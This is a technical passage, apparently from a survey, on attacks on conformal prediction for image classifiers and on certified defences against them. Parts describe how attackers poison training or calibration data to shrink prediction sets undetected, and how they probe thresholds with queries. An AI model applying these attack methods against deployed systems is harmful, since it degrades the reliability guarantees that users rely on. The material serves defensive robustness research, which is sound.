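Random contamination can reduce coverage if the false examples are unusually easy, such as duplicates of simple cases, but the loss is small. In the worst case, every false example scores below the threshold, so G(q) is 1 and coverage is (0.9 − ε)/(1 − ε), or 89.5% for ε = 5%. Random contamination of 5% therefore lowers coverage by at most about half a percentage point, while deliberate poisoning of 5% lowers it by five points. The effect of poisoning is ten times larger because the attacker chooses which examples to replace. Nine out of ten randomly chosen examples were already below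 the threshold, and lowering their scores doesn't move it.

Accidental labelling errors can do as much harm as an attack if they fall on examples that are hard for the model and match the model's mistakes. This could happen when annotators see the model's prediction first and accept it in doubtful cases. If the 50 hardest of the 999 photographs are given the model's top-ranked label in this way, and their scores fall far enough, coverage is 85%, as it is under poisoning. The favourable results on label noise therefore apply only when the errors are independent of how difficult the examples are for the model, or tend to produce high scores. A test set labelled by the same annotators would not reveal the problem, because its labels contain the same kind of errors. The calibration and test data are then exchangeable, and measured coverage is 90% for the recorded labels, not the true ones.

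### Poisoning the training data

Split conformal prediction fixes the model before calibration, so poisoned training data leave average coverage at 90% if the calibration data are clean. But the poisoning can make the prediction sets larger and let an attacker change how the model behaves on particular inputs.

Li and colleagues built such an attack. Their attacker does not know the victim's model or training data but has similar data and can train a comparable model on it. The attacker tries to shrink or widen the prediction sets for chosen inputs while keeping the predicted labels and overall coverage the same to avoid detection.

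The size of a prediction set is a whole number, so it gives the attacker no useful gradient. Li and colleagues replace it with a smooth penalty that compares the scores of the target's labels with the calibration scores. Retraining a network for every small alteration to an image would take far too long, so they estimate how a doctored image would change the model's parameters from the gradients of the training loss on the original and doctored images. They then optimise the attack against the least favourable model near the estimated one, so that it still works when the victim trains from a different random start.

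At a 90% nominal level, altering 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, each within a bound of 16/255, shrank the average set for the target inputs from 2.0 labels to about 1.04. The smallest size the attack could aim for was one label. Random noise of the same size shrank the sets by less than a third. Overall coverage stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model, so an operator monitoring it would have seen nothing unusual. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the attack to enlarge the sets instead, and it enlarged them more than random noise did.

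Li and colleagues design the shrinking attack to keep the correct label on top. The doctor in their example would skip a second look at a case that deserved one, but would still see the correct answer. An attacker would do more harm by removing correct labels or adding chosen wrong ones, and Li and colleagues say their method extends easily to both.

Three existing defences against poisoning weakened the attack without stopping it, so Li and colleagues' description of such defences as ineffective is somewhat too strong. With the probability score, the attack shrank prediction sets by an average of 46% without a defence and by 34% to 39% with one. With the method that Gendler and colleagues designed against altered test inputs, the reduction was 49% without a further defence and 24% to 38% with one.

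Clean calibration data preserve coverage only if the attacker cannot make the training depend on them. Scholten and Günnemann point out that an attacker who knows the calibration set could manipulate the training so that the model does better on those examples than on new ones. The simplest way would be to add calibration examples to the training data. If the model memorises the 50 hardest of the 999 calibration examples, their scores drop, the threshold moves down by 50 ranks, and coverage falls to 85%, even though the calibration data are unchanged.

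Full conformal prediction, an older variant, uses the same data for training and calibration, so doctored training examples violate exchangeability directly. A check of coverage could then expose the attack. To keep coverage valid, Li and colleagues study a setting in which the attacker knows a pre-trained model that the victim then fine-tunes.

### Splitting the data and voting

Scholten and Günnemann want to protect each prediction set against both lost and added labels. Their method limits how far any one example's influence can spread.

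1. Split the training data into parts and train a separate classifier on each.
2. Score a label by the share of classifiers that vote for it, with more votes giving a lower nonconformity score.
3. Split the calibration data into parts and compute a separate threshold on each.
4. For a new input, form one prediction set per threshold, and return the labels that appear in enough of these sets.

The method assigns each example to a part based only on its content, using the sum of the pixel values for images. An attacker who adds, deletes or relabels one example therefore changes only one part, and cannot move other examples between parts by reordering the data.

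With 22 calibration parts and a 90% nominal level, a label enters the final set if it appears in at least 18 of the 22 individual sets. An attacker who changes four calibration examples can alter at most four of those sets, so a label that appears in all 22 stays in the final set. With five changes, the method cannot certify that any label will stay in. It can withstand many more changes meant to add labels, because a label that appears in only two sets stays out even if the attacker adds it to 15 more.

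Scholten and Günnemann tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images for calibration and 9,000 for testing.

| Examples the attacker may change | Parts | Coverage, clean | Average set | Sets that provably lose no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 calibration | 22 calibration | 90.2% | 0.94 labels | over 93% |
| 4 training | 100 training | 90.7% | 3.18 labels | over 34% |
| 3 training and 3 calibration | 100 training, 40 calibration | 92% | 3.41 labels | over 31% |

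Against 15 changed calibration examples, the first configuration still guarantees for over 87% of the test images that no label can be added.

Splitting the calibration data barely increases set size, but it may not add much protection. An ordinary predictor has a single threshold, and four changed examples move it by at most four ranks. The attacker can remove the true label only if its score lies in that gap, which happens for about 0.4% of new images. The sets here contain few wrong labels that an attacker could remove instead, so an ordinary predictor would probably keep more than 93% of its sets intact. The certificate for the vote is weaker because it assumes that one changed example can alter an individual set completely, when one example among about 45 moves that part's threshold by only one rank.

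The gain is clearer against poisoned training data, because no comparable rank argument limits how much a few doctored examples can change a single network. But each of the 100 classifiers is trained on only a hundredth of the training images and is much less accurate, and the average set has more than three labels. Even then, only about a third of the sets are provably safe against four doctored training images.

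Scholten and Günnemann's proof sketch for the vote's coverage guarantee treats the number of sets that contain the true label as binomial, as if the sets were independent. But all the sets are for the same test input, and when that input is hard, many of them tend to miss the true label at once. Without independence, we know only that the average number of misses is at most 2.2 out of 22. Five or more misses could then occur up to 2.2/5 = 44% of the time, so this argument alone guarantees only 56% coverage. The measured coverage of 90.2% suggests that the dependence does little harm in this experiment.

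The method is harder to use on larger problems because it trains each classifier on a small part of the training data. Scholten and Günnemann report that on datasets such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, these classifiers lose accuracy, and the score built from their votes becomes less useful. The calibration set is easier to divide. At the 90% level each part needs at least nine examples, so 22 parts need about 200.

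## Attackers who know the conformal procedure

Keeping a conformal predictor's score function, threshold, α and calibration data secret offers little protection, because an attacker can do most of the damage without knowing them. Knowing the procedure helps an attacker more when the defender has prepared for particular attacks, because the attacker can then use a different one.

### What each piece of knowledge adds

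The model's parameters are the most useful thing for an attacker to know, because they give exact gradients. An attacker without them can estimate a gradient from the model's outputs. The SPSA attack does this by comparing the model's loss when a small random pattern is added to the input with its loss when the same pattern is subtracted. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) tested SPSA on OrganAMNIST, a collection of abdominal CT images with 11 labels. The calibration and test images were attacked in the same way, so coverage stayed near 90%, but the prediction sets grew. With the APS score and an ordinarily trained network, sets averaged 1.3 labels on clean images, 7.7 under SPSA and 8.9 under PGD, which uses the exact gradient. Hiding the gradient therefore reduced the average set size under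 attack by about one label.

An attacker who knows the score function can work out which change in the probabilities to aim for. Lowering the true label's probability always raises the score 1 − p(y | x), but it can lower the APS score, as the road-sign example showed.

Knowing the threshold does not increase the largest loss of coverage an attacker can cause. Whatever the threshold is, the attacker causes that loss by raising every true label's score as far as the perturbation set allows. But an attacker who knows the threshold can stop as soon as the true label drops out of the prediction set, which makes the alteration smaller and harder to notice. The attacker can also choose which labels the set contains. In the road-sign example, a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to be included, and the clean set is {yield, stop}. An attacker who knows this can aim for 0.55 for "yield", 0.21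 for "no entry", 0.19 for "stop" and 0.05 for "speed limit". The set becomes {yield, no entry}, which is the same size as before, so an operator who monitors set sizes sees nothing unusual.

An attacker who knows α, the model and the score can estimate the threshold by calibrating on similar data. If the attacker and the defender each use 999 examples from the same distribution, their thresholds' coverage on clean data differs by less than 2.7 percentage points about 95% of the time. The attacker can also find the threshold from prediction sets, because it lies between the highest score of an included label and the lowest score of an excluded one. An attacker who can compute scores and construct inputs with scores inside this range can halve it with each query, so ten queries shrink a range of 0.2 to about 0.0002.

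An attacker who has the calibration set can compute the exact threshold. In split conformal prediction, the attacker learns nothing else about the prediction sets from it, because they depend on the calibration data only through the threshold.

### Enlarging the sets without the threshold

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack called OPSA (optimal size attack) for an attacker who knows the model and the true label but neither α nor the threshold. Within the permitted limit, it looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

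M(x′) = Σₖ σ((fₖ(x′) − f_y(x′)) / T)

The sum runs over all labels k, where fₖ is the network's raw output for label k, before conversion into a probability, and y is the true label. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the positive constant T controls how sharply it rises. A label contributes nearly 1 if its raw output is far above the true label's and nearly 0 if it is far below. The true label always contributes one half. When T is very small, M is the rank of the true label minus one half.

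With the score 1 − p(y | x), a set that contains the true label must also contain every label to which the model assigns a higher probability. If the true label ranks fifth, any set that covers it has at least five labels, whatever the threshold.

Bao and colleagues used T = 1, which simplifies each term to pₖ/(pₖ + p_y), where p is probability. For the clean road sign, with "stop" at 0.30, M is 1.54. Suppose an attack changes the probabilities to 0.50 for "yield", 0.25 for "no entry", 0.20 for "stop" and 0.05 for "speed limit". M rises to 1.97 and "stop" drops to third place, so any set that includes it has at least three labels.

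They ran the attack for ten steps, with changes of at most 8/255 per value, on networks that had undergone various kinds of adversarial training. For CIFAR-10 they calibrated on 2,000 images and tested on 8,000, and attacked both groups with the same method. Coverage stayed between about 88% and 91%, at a nominal level of 90%. The average sets, out of 10 labels, were:

| Adversarial training method | Clean images | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | OPSA |
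|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 2.66 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 3.95 | 5.40 |
| OPSA | 1.24 | 3.24 | 2.36 | 3.11 |

AutoAttack lowered the TRADES network's accuracy more than OPSA did (to 48.7%, compared with 51.6%), but it produced much smaller prediction sets. This is probably because AutoAttack is designed only to make the top answer wrong, while OPSA keeps pushing other labels above the true one. On CIFAR-100, the TRADES network's sets grew from 8.8 labels on clean images to 32.3 under OPSA.

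OPSA beat PGD by at most 4% in the table, and PGD did better on the network trained against OPSA. Neither attack uses the threshold, but both multiplied the size of the sets on three of the four networks. Bao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the threshold, so their results don't measure how much that knowledge would help.

### Calibrating on attacked data

Attacking the calibration and test images in the same way preserved coverage in these experiments. Bao and colleagues point out that exchangeability also holds if the attack alters only a random subset of inputs, as long as the calibration data receive the same treatment. It fails if the attacker picks inputs by a rule that the defender does not apply to the calibration data. It can also fail if the attack uses the threshold, because the threshold depends on the calibration examples but not on the new one.

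A defender can't know the attack's strength in advance either. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, which first appeared in November 2025 and then at the ICML conference in 2026, studies what happens when the calibration attack has strength ε_cal and the test attack has strength ε_test. To first order, the argument gives

coverage ≈ 1 − α + g · c · (ε_cal − ε_test)

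where g is the density of the true-label scores at the threshold, and c is the average length of the model's gradient for examples near it. A stronger calibration attack raises the threshold and therefore coverage. If the user tolerates an error of β in either direction, the test strength may differ from the calibration strength by up to β/(g · c). The bound in the first version of the paper is twice as steep, because its derivation counts the difference between the two strengths twice.

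The theorem assumes the score 1 − p(y | x), a smooth distribution of scores with positive density at the threshold, and attacks weak enough for a linear approximation. It also assumes that both attacks take one step along the gradient of the true label's probability. The experiments in the first version also used a single-step gradient attack.

For a vision transformer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the results fit the formula. With a calibration strength of 8/255, coverage fell almost in a straight line from 93.0% at a test strength of 2/255 to 85.2% at 14/255. It stayed between 88% and 92% for test strengths from 4/255 to 10/255. The sets contained about 8 of the 10 labels throughout. The paper's tables also include networks that had undergone adversarial training at different strengths:

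| Training strength | Coverage, test at 2/255 | Coverage, test at 8/255 | Coverage, test at 14/255 | Average set, test at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

In the last two rows, the weakest attack lowers coverage the most, which contradicts the formula. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255 can choose to change it by only 2/255. This cuts coverage to 70.7% for the network trained at 12/255, although its coverage is 90.0% when tested at the calibration strength. Calibrating against a stronger attack lowers coverage for these networks. At a test strength of 10/255, raising the calibration strength from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered coverage from 92.2% to 87.1% for the network trained at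 16/255, but raised it from 88.2% to 93.1% for the one trained on clean images.

One plausible explanation is that a network trained on strong single-step attacks learns to recognise the images those attacks produce but stays vulnerable to others. The sets of 1.1 labels also suggest this, since the adversarially trained networks that Liu and colleagues tested under AutoAttack needed 2.5 labels on CIFAR-10. The claim that coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack can therefore be relied on only for some of the networks in the paper's own tables. The summary of the first version said that coverage would stay within "any chosen tolerance band" over a range of test strengths, whereas the conference abstract says only that it can.

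Strength is also a single number, meaningful only within one family of attacks. An attacker who sees that the defender calibrated on single-step attacks can switch to a multi-step attack, or one with a different objective, while keeping the same limit on each value. The theorem then does not bound coverage.

### The order of moves

Calibrating on attacked data works if the attacker chooses the attack before the defender calibrates, but in deployment the defender usually sets the threshold first.

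The earlier example with standard normal scores shows what this costs. Suppose that a weak attack raises every true-label score by 0.5 and a strong one raises every score by 1, and that the calibration set is large. Coverage is then:

| Defender calibrates on | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean data | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| weak attack | 96% | 90% | 78% |
| strong attack | 99% | 96% | 90% |

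If the attacker moves first, the defender can always choose the row that gives 90% coverage. If the defender moves first, the attacker uses the strong attack regardless, so the defender must calibrate on it and accept larger prediction sets for every input. This maintains 90% coverage only if the table includes every attack available to the attacker. If an attacker discovers a way to raise scores by 2, coverage in the last row falls to 61%.

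### A game with a known list of attacks

Luo and colleagues model this contest as a zero-sum game. The attacker picks an attack from a list, and the defender picks a network. The payoff is the average size of the prediction sets, which the attacker tries to increase and the defender tries to reduce. Coverage is not part of the payoff. For each network, the defender computes one threshold per listed attack and uses the highest. Luo and colleagues prove that coverage is then at least 1 − α under every attack on the list, if the calibration and test data are exchangeable before the attack.

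Their list for the medical images contains FGSM, PGD, SPSA, the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and no attack at all. The defender chooses among a network trained on clean images and three trained against FGSM, PGD and SPSA. On OrganAMNIST, with the APS score and the highest threshold, the average sets out of 11 labels were:

| Defender's network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | CW | No attack |
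|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on clean images | 9.58 | 8.93 | 9.46 | 9.34 | 5.01 |
| trained against FGSM | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| trained against PGD | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| trained against SPSA | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.34 |

When nobody attacks, using the highest threshold gives the network trained on clean images sets of 5.0 labels, which cover 99.7% of images. Calibration on clean data gives it sets of 1.3 labels. For the adversarially trained networks, using the highest threshold enlarges the sets by at most about a tenth of a label.

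If we treat this table as the game, the solution is for the defender to use the network trained against FGSM and the attacker to use PGD, which gives sets averaging 1.47 labels. Neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Picking one of the four networks at random would give an average of 3.5 labels under FGSM. Luo and colleagues compute the payoffs on separate images and add two combined models, but they also report that the best strategy is often a single robust network and that it beats choosing uniformly. The differences between the three robust networks are small, at two to five times the reported standard deviation of 0.02.

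The coverage theorem protects against an attacker who applies one listed attack to every image, but not against one who picks the most effective listed attack for each image. Suppose two attacks each push the true label out of the prediction set for a different 10% of images. Coverage is 90% under either attack, but 80% if the attacker chooses image by image. With five entries on the list and α = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only 50% coverage against this attacker. The method of Carlevaro and colleagues protects against this attacker by keeping the worst version of each calibration example, although it also depends on a list.

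Some measured coverage was also lower than the theorem allows. With VRCP-I, a robust method that takes a label's lowest score over perturbed copies of the input, coverage for the three adversarially trained networks ranged from 79.5% to 89.7%. Every attack in the test was on the list, and taking the highest of several thresholds cannot reduce coverage. The calibration and test scores must therefore have differed in a way the theorem does not allow.

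The attacker in this game also knows less than a real one might. Luo and colleagues define the attack on the test images as one computed on the network trained on clean images, whichever network the defender uses. The prediction sets in the lower rows of the table may be small partly because the attacks were computed on a different network from the defender's.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves does not matter in a zero-sum game with finitely many options on each side, provided both sides can randomise and neither sees the other's draw. A defender who mixes several networks therefore loses nothing by announcing the probabilities, but does lose if the attacker can find out which network will answer, as with any randomised defence. The theorem also assumes that the listed options include every move available to each side. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust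 Conformal Prediction* (Luo et al., 2026), a later paper, extends the experiments to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and proves that the equilibrium strategy keeps valid coverage against an optimal adversary restricted to "a known attack space".

### A guarantee for all permitted inputs at once

Calibration on attacked data gives a promise about one attack at a time. For an attack A fixed in advance,

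P(Y ∈ C(A(X))) ≥ 1 − α

Even if this held for every attack on a long list, it would not protect against an attacker who chooses an attack after seeing the input and the threshold. With the saw-toothed model from the strip example, moving every input by the same distance, for any distance up to 0.009, leaves the inputs almost uniformly distributed, so coverage stays at about 90%. An attacker who picks the distance separately for each input reduces coverage to zero.

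To make the attacker's knowledge irrelevant, the guarantee has to cover all permitted inputs at once:

P(Y ∈ C(x′) for every x′ in B(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here the probability is over clean draws of the calibration data and the new example, and the attacker chooses x′ after the draw. The attacker may know the model, the score, α, the threshold and every calibration example, but must still submit some x′ in B(X). The inequality already covers every point in B(X).

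## Worst-case robust coverage

Worst-case robust coverage means that, with probability at least 1 − α over clean draws, the prediction set contains the true label at every input the attacker is allowed to submit. A draw counts as a failure if the set omits the true label at even one of these inputs, whether or not a real attacker would find it.

### One inequality for every attack rule

Call a prediction set non-random if the calibration data and the submitted input determine it completely. An attack rule A is any function that takes the whole draw (the clean input, its label and the calibration data) and returns some input in B(X). For a non-random set,

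P(Y ∈ C(x′) for every x′ in B(X)) = the lowest P(Y ∈ C(A)) over all attack rules A

The proof has two halves.

1. Take any rule A. Whenever the set contains Y at every permitted input, it contains Y at the one that A returns. Coverage under A is therefore at least as high as the left-hand side.
2. Take the rule that submits a permitted input whose set omits Y if there is one, and otherwise submits X unchanged. Against this rule, the set contains Y exactly when it contains Y at every permitted input. Coverage under this rule equals the left-hand side.

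The rule in step 2 uses the label, and an attacker who doesn't know the label may do less damage. Suppose a blurred sign is equally likely to be "stop" or "yield", and the attacker can submit one of two altered versions. The set for one version omits "stop" and the set for the other omits "yield". An attacker who knows the label can always submit the version whose set omits it, so worst-case coverage of such signs is zero. If the attacker has to guess the label, this succeeds only half the time.

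Papers write this definition in different ways. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) puts "for all perturbations" outside the probability. Read literally, that requires coverage only for each fixed shift applied to every input, which does not protect the saw-toothed model, but the paper's proofs establish the stronger version. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* requires coverage for every random input that always stays in the ball around X. Such an input may depend on the label and the calibration data, so this version agrees with the definition given above.

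### Adding M to the threshold

Suppose that no permitted change raises the score of any label by more than M:

s(x′, y) ≤ s(x, y) + M for every x′ in B(x) and every label y

The defender calibrates on clean data as usual to obtain the threshold q, then uses q + M instead. If a label's score at the clean input is at most q, its score at any permitted input is at most q + M, so the new set keeps every label that the ordinary set would contain for the clean input. The ordinary set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, so with at least that probability the new set contains the true label at every permitted input, which is worst-case robust coverage.

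Gendler and colleagues proved this for attacks of bounded Euclidean length. The proof applies the coverage theorem only to the clean example, which is exchangeable with the calibration data.

In the example with standard normal scores, M = 1 raises the threshold from 1.28 to 2.28, just as calibration on the strong attack does. Coverage of clean inputs rises to about 98.9%, and the prediction set also includes every wrong label that scores between 1.28 and 2.28.

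M may depend on the calibration data, because the argument works separately for each draw. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses this for automatic controllers, where changes in the control policy, rather than an attacker, change the scores. It also combines the added M with a guarantee for a fixed calibration set. To have at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets, a user with 999 examples would take the 938th score instead of the 900th and then add M.

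### Bounding each score separately

M has to be large enough for the most sensitive input, but most inputs are less sensitive. Zargarbashi and colleagues' 2024 paper on efficient sets therefore bounds each score individually. Jeary and colleagues describe two ways to use such bounds.

At test time, the defender can compute a lower limit on each label's score over the ball around the received input, and include the label if this limit is at most the ordinary threshold. The clean input lies in that ball, so the limit can't exceed the label's clean score. If an attack isn't reversible, the defender needs a different ball. For example, if the attacker can only insert words into a text, the ball must contain the texts that can be reached by deleting words.

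Alternatively, the defender can account for attacks during calibration by replacing each calibration score with an upper bound on the score within the ball around that example, then computing the threshold from these bounds. If the bounds are exact, each is the score under the best possible attack on that example. One fixed function then produces all 1,000 worst-case scores, so they are exchangeable and the rank argument applies to them. The new example's worst-case score is at or below the threshold with probability 90%, which is the event in the definition. PGD can't replace the exact bound, because it may miss the highest score and leave the threshold too low. A bound that is too high preserves coverage but makes the prediction sets larger.

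Suppose an attacker can raise the true-label score by 2 for a random half of the inputs and cannot change it for the rest. Adding M = 2 raises the threshold from 1.28 to 3.28, and coverage under the best attack is 95%, five points above the 90% target. Calibrating on the exact worst-case scores gives a threshold of 2.85 and coverage of 90%.

### A lower bound for the uncorrected predictor

A defender who wants small sets may prefer to keep the ordinary threshold and work out how far an attack could lower coverage. If no change raises a score by more than M, every example whose clean score is at most q − M stays covered under any attack. In the normal example, q − M is 0.28, and 61% of clean scores lie below it. A second theorem by Gendler and colleagues shows that worst-case coverage is at least τ, the highest level whose calibration threshold is at most q − M.

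*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* reports a mistake in this theorem. The coverage in the theorem is an average over calibration sets, so it is a fixed number, but τ depends on the calibration set. The proof relies on a lemma that holds only when τ is fixed beforehand. With 999 standard normal scores, τ varies around 61% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the attack raises every score by exactly 1, τ, the supposed lower bound, exceeds the true coverage about half the time. The same error is in one proposition of the 2024 paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues, but it does not affect the theorem about adding M.

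The repair uses a second held-out set of m examples, which the defender looks at only after fixing the threshold. The defender counts how many of these examples the ordinary prediction set would still cover under the worst permitted change, and subtracts a margin for sampling error based on the binomial distribution. If 610 of 1,000 examples pass and the defender wants 95% confidence, the certified coverage is about 55%. The margin is this wide because the guarantee holds for all radii at once. Coverage can only fall as the radius grows, so the defender needs to control only m − 1 well-chosen radii and divide the permitted error among them.

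### Smoothing the score

For an ordinary neural network, nobody knows a useful M. Gendler and colleagues obtain one by changing the score. Let v be random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input value, and let Φ be the standard normal distribution function. The smoothed score is

s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of s(x + v, y) over the noise)

The base score must lie between 0 and 1. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs come from heavily overlapping distributions, so their average scores can't differ much for any network. By a known result on smoothing, s̃ changes by at most r/σ when the input moves a distance r, so M = r/σ.

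The CIFAR experiments use r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, so M is 0.5. In the road-sign example, suppose the threshold of 0.80 and the four probabilities are averages over noisy copies. On the transformed scale, 0.80 becomes 0.84. Adding 0.5 gives 1.34, which corresponds to 0.91 on the original scale. A label now needs an average probability of only 0.09, so "no entry", with 0.10, joins "yield" and "stop" in the prediction set.

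A larger σ makes M smaller but degrades the images, and a network that classifies the degraded images poorly gives large sets. Gendler and colleagues therefore train on noisy images and find that σ = 2r works well. Most of the gain in coverage comes without raising the threshold. With the smoothed probability score and the ordinary threshold, coverage under an attack designed for smoothed models was 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 87.1% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on ImageNet, compared with 27% to 38% for the ordinary predictor under PGD. Raising the threshold brought coverage slightly above 90%.

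### The sampling gap

The average over all possible noise can't be computed exactly, so Gendler and colleagues estimate it from 256 noisy copies per image, or 64 on ImageNet. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the limit r/σ applies to the exact average and that the original method doesn't account for the estimation error. The method therefore had no guarantee as implemented.

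Putting a separate confidence interval around each estimate is not enough, because the threshold depends on all the calibration scores at once. If each of 10,000 intervals is right with probability 99.9% and the errors are independent, the probability that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

Yan and colleagues avoid this by making the estimate itself the score. Every calibration and test image gets its own fresh noise, so the estimated scores are exchangeable and the ordinary theorem applies to them directly. Only the new example still needs an allowance for sampling error, which takes three steps:

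1. from the estimate at the clean image to the exact average there, with an error of at most b;
2. from the exact average at the clean image to the exact average at the altered one, which costs r/σ on the transformed scale;
3. from the exact average at the altered image to the estimate there, again with an error of at most b.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, implies that steps 1 and 3 each fail with probability at most β if b = √(ln(1/β) / 2N), where N is the number of noisy copies. The defender compensates by calibrating at level 1 − α + 2β.

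With N = 256 and β = 0.001, b is 0.116. In the road-sign example, adding b raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.916, the shift of 0.5 raises it to 0.970, and adding b again raises it to 1.086. No score can exceed 1, so every label enters the set. The same happened in the experiments, where the original method with the repair returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

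Yan and colleagues then changed the base score so that the allowances would add fewer labels. Raising the threshold adds few labels if few scores lie just above it. They rank each score among those of 500 extra held-out images and pass the rank through a steep S-shaped curve centred at 0.9, which pushes most scores close to 0 or 1. An increasing transformation like this leaves ordinary prediction sets unchanged, but it changes the robust sets because the method averages the transformed scores over noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, the average set fell from 10 labels to 2.29, and to 1.82 with 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256. On CIFAR-100, it fell to 26.1 labels, or 18.3 when the network's training also simulated the robust procedure. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.25, the probability score still gave all 1,000 labels until they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper one, which reduced the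 average to 59.

### Bounds that need no sampling

A network verifier computes limits on a network's outputs for all inputs in a ball. The simplest kind passes ranges through the network layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2a − 3b, and a and b each lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −3 and 2. These limits are valid but can be loose. If a and b are always equal, the true range is only −1 to 0, but the method doesn't track how a and b are related. The limits get looser with depth, and exact verifiers are slow.

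Jeary and colleagues use verifiers in both of their methods. The methods work with any measure of distance that the verifier supports, including the largest change to any pixel, and for numerical predictions as well as labels. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.02, their prediction sets had almost the same distribution of sizes as those of an ordinary conformal predictor. But verification doesn't scale to large networks, and *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* reports that the method could not be run on ImageNet.

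That paper instead uses networks built so that no output can change by more than the input does. It pairs them with the score

s(x, y) = 1 − σ((f_y(x) − b) / T)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the OPSA attack, f_y is the network's raw output for label y, and b and T are constants (b is no longer the sampling error). The slope of this function is at most 1/(4T), so M = r/(4T). For example, M is 0.05 when T = 0.1 and r = 0.02. M takes almost no time to calculate, and because it is the same for every input, correcting at calibration time gives the same prediction sets as correcting at test time.

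On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.02, the sets averaged 111 labels and covered 97.4% of test images, at 0.012 seconds per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues' 2024 smoothing method, with 1,024 noisy copies, took 7.9 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels. This is weak evidence against smoothing in general, since Yan and colleagues had averaged 59 labels with smoothing at a radius more than ten times as large, although the networks differ and the papers may scale pixel values differently. The faster method also has a narrower scope, because its guarantee covers only Euclidean distance and its network needs a special design that excludes the usual attention layers, on which language models rely.

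Li argues that a defender should first look for scores the attacker can't influence, for which M is zero, and then bound the damage to other scores.

### One noisy copy per input

Smoothing takes a lot of compute because each prediction requires running the network hundreds or thousands of times. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reduces the number of runs by recording only whether each noisy score passes a cut-off, which allows tighter confidence intervals. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one run per input. They add noise once to each calibration image and once to the test image, then calibrate as usual but at a higher nominal level. They report prediction sets about as large as those the binary method produces with 70 to 110 runs per input.

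The argument bounds the coverage probability directly and leaves the scores alone. Hold the clean input, its label, the calibration data and the calibration noise fixed. Let p be the probability, over the test noise alone, that the set contains the true label. Moving the input by at most r can't reduce this probability below

c(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Some inputs have a p near 1 and others a much lower p, and only the average is known to be at least the nominal level. The function c is convex (it curves upwards), so the average of c(p) is at least c of the average p. Coverage under attack is therefore at least c(nominal level). To guarantee 90% coverage under attack when r/σ = 0.5, the nominal level has to be 96.3%. With 999 calibration examples, the threshold is then the 963rd score.

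The resulting promise is weaker than worst-case robust coverage:

average over clean draws of [ the lowest P(Y ∈ C(x′ + noise)) over x′ in B(X) ] ≥ 1 − α

The attacker picks the worst permitted input for each draw and may know the threshold, the label and the calibration noise, but the system draws the test noise afterwards. The earlier methods guarantee that a label in the clean set stays in the set under attack. This method guarantees only that the true label is in the set often enough on average over the noise. Worst-case coverage also no longer equals coverage against every attack rule, because that equality assumed a non-random set. The same problem affects the usual APS score, which contains a random number, and the repair by Yan and colleagues, because Hoeffding's inequality in step 3 assumes that the attacker chose the altered image without knowing its noise.

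In the saw-toothed model, suppose that the attacker can again move the input by 0.009, but the pattern now continues past both ends of the interval. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, five times the width of a tooth, is then added to the input. Wherever the attacker puts the input, the noisy version is equally likely to land in any part of a tooth, so coverage stays at 90%. The formula guarantees only 86.5%, but raising the nominal level to 92.8% would raise the guarantee to 90%.

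Suppose the noise is the same fixed number for every query and the attacker knows it. The attacker can subtract it and move the input so that the noisy version lands exactly in a strip, which drops coverage to practically zero. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can break coverage if the noise is fixed.

An attacker can exploit fresh noise by submitting the same input repeatedly. At the nominal level of 92.8%, the saw-toothed model's prediction set misses the true label with probability 7.2% on each submission, so 31 submissions give a 90% chance of at least one miss. A non-random set with worst-case robust coverage is the same every time for a given input, and for at least 90% of clean draws, no permitted alteration makes it miss the true label. Reusing the noise would make resubmitting the same input useless, but the noise would then have to stay secret.

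### Cheaper certificates for a single answer

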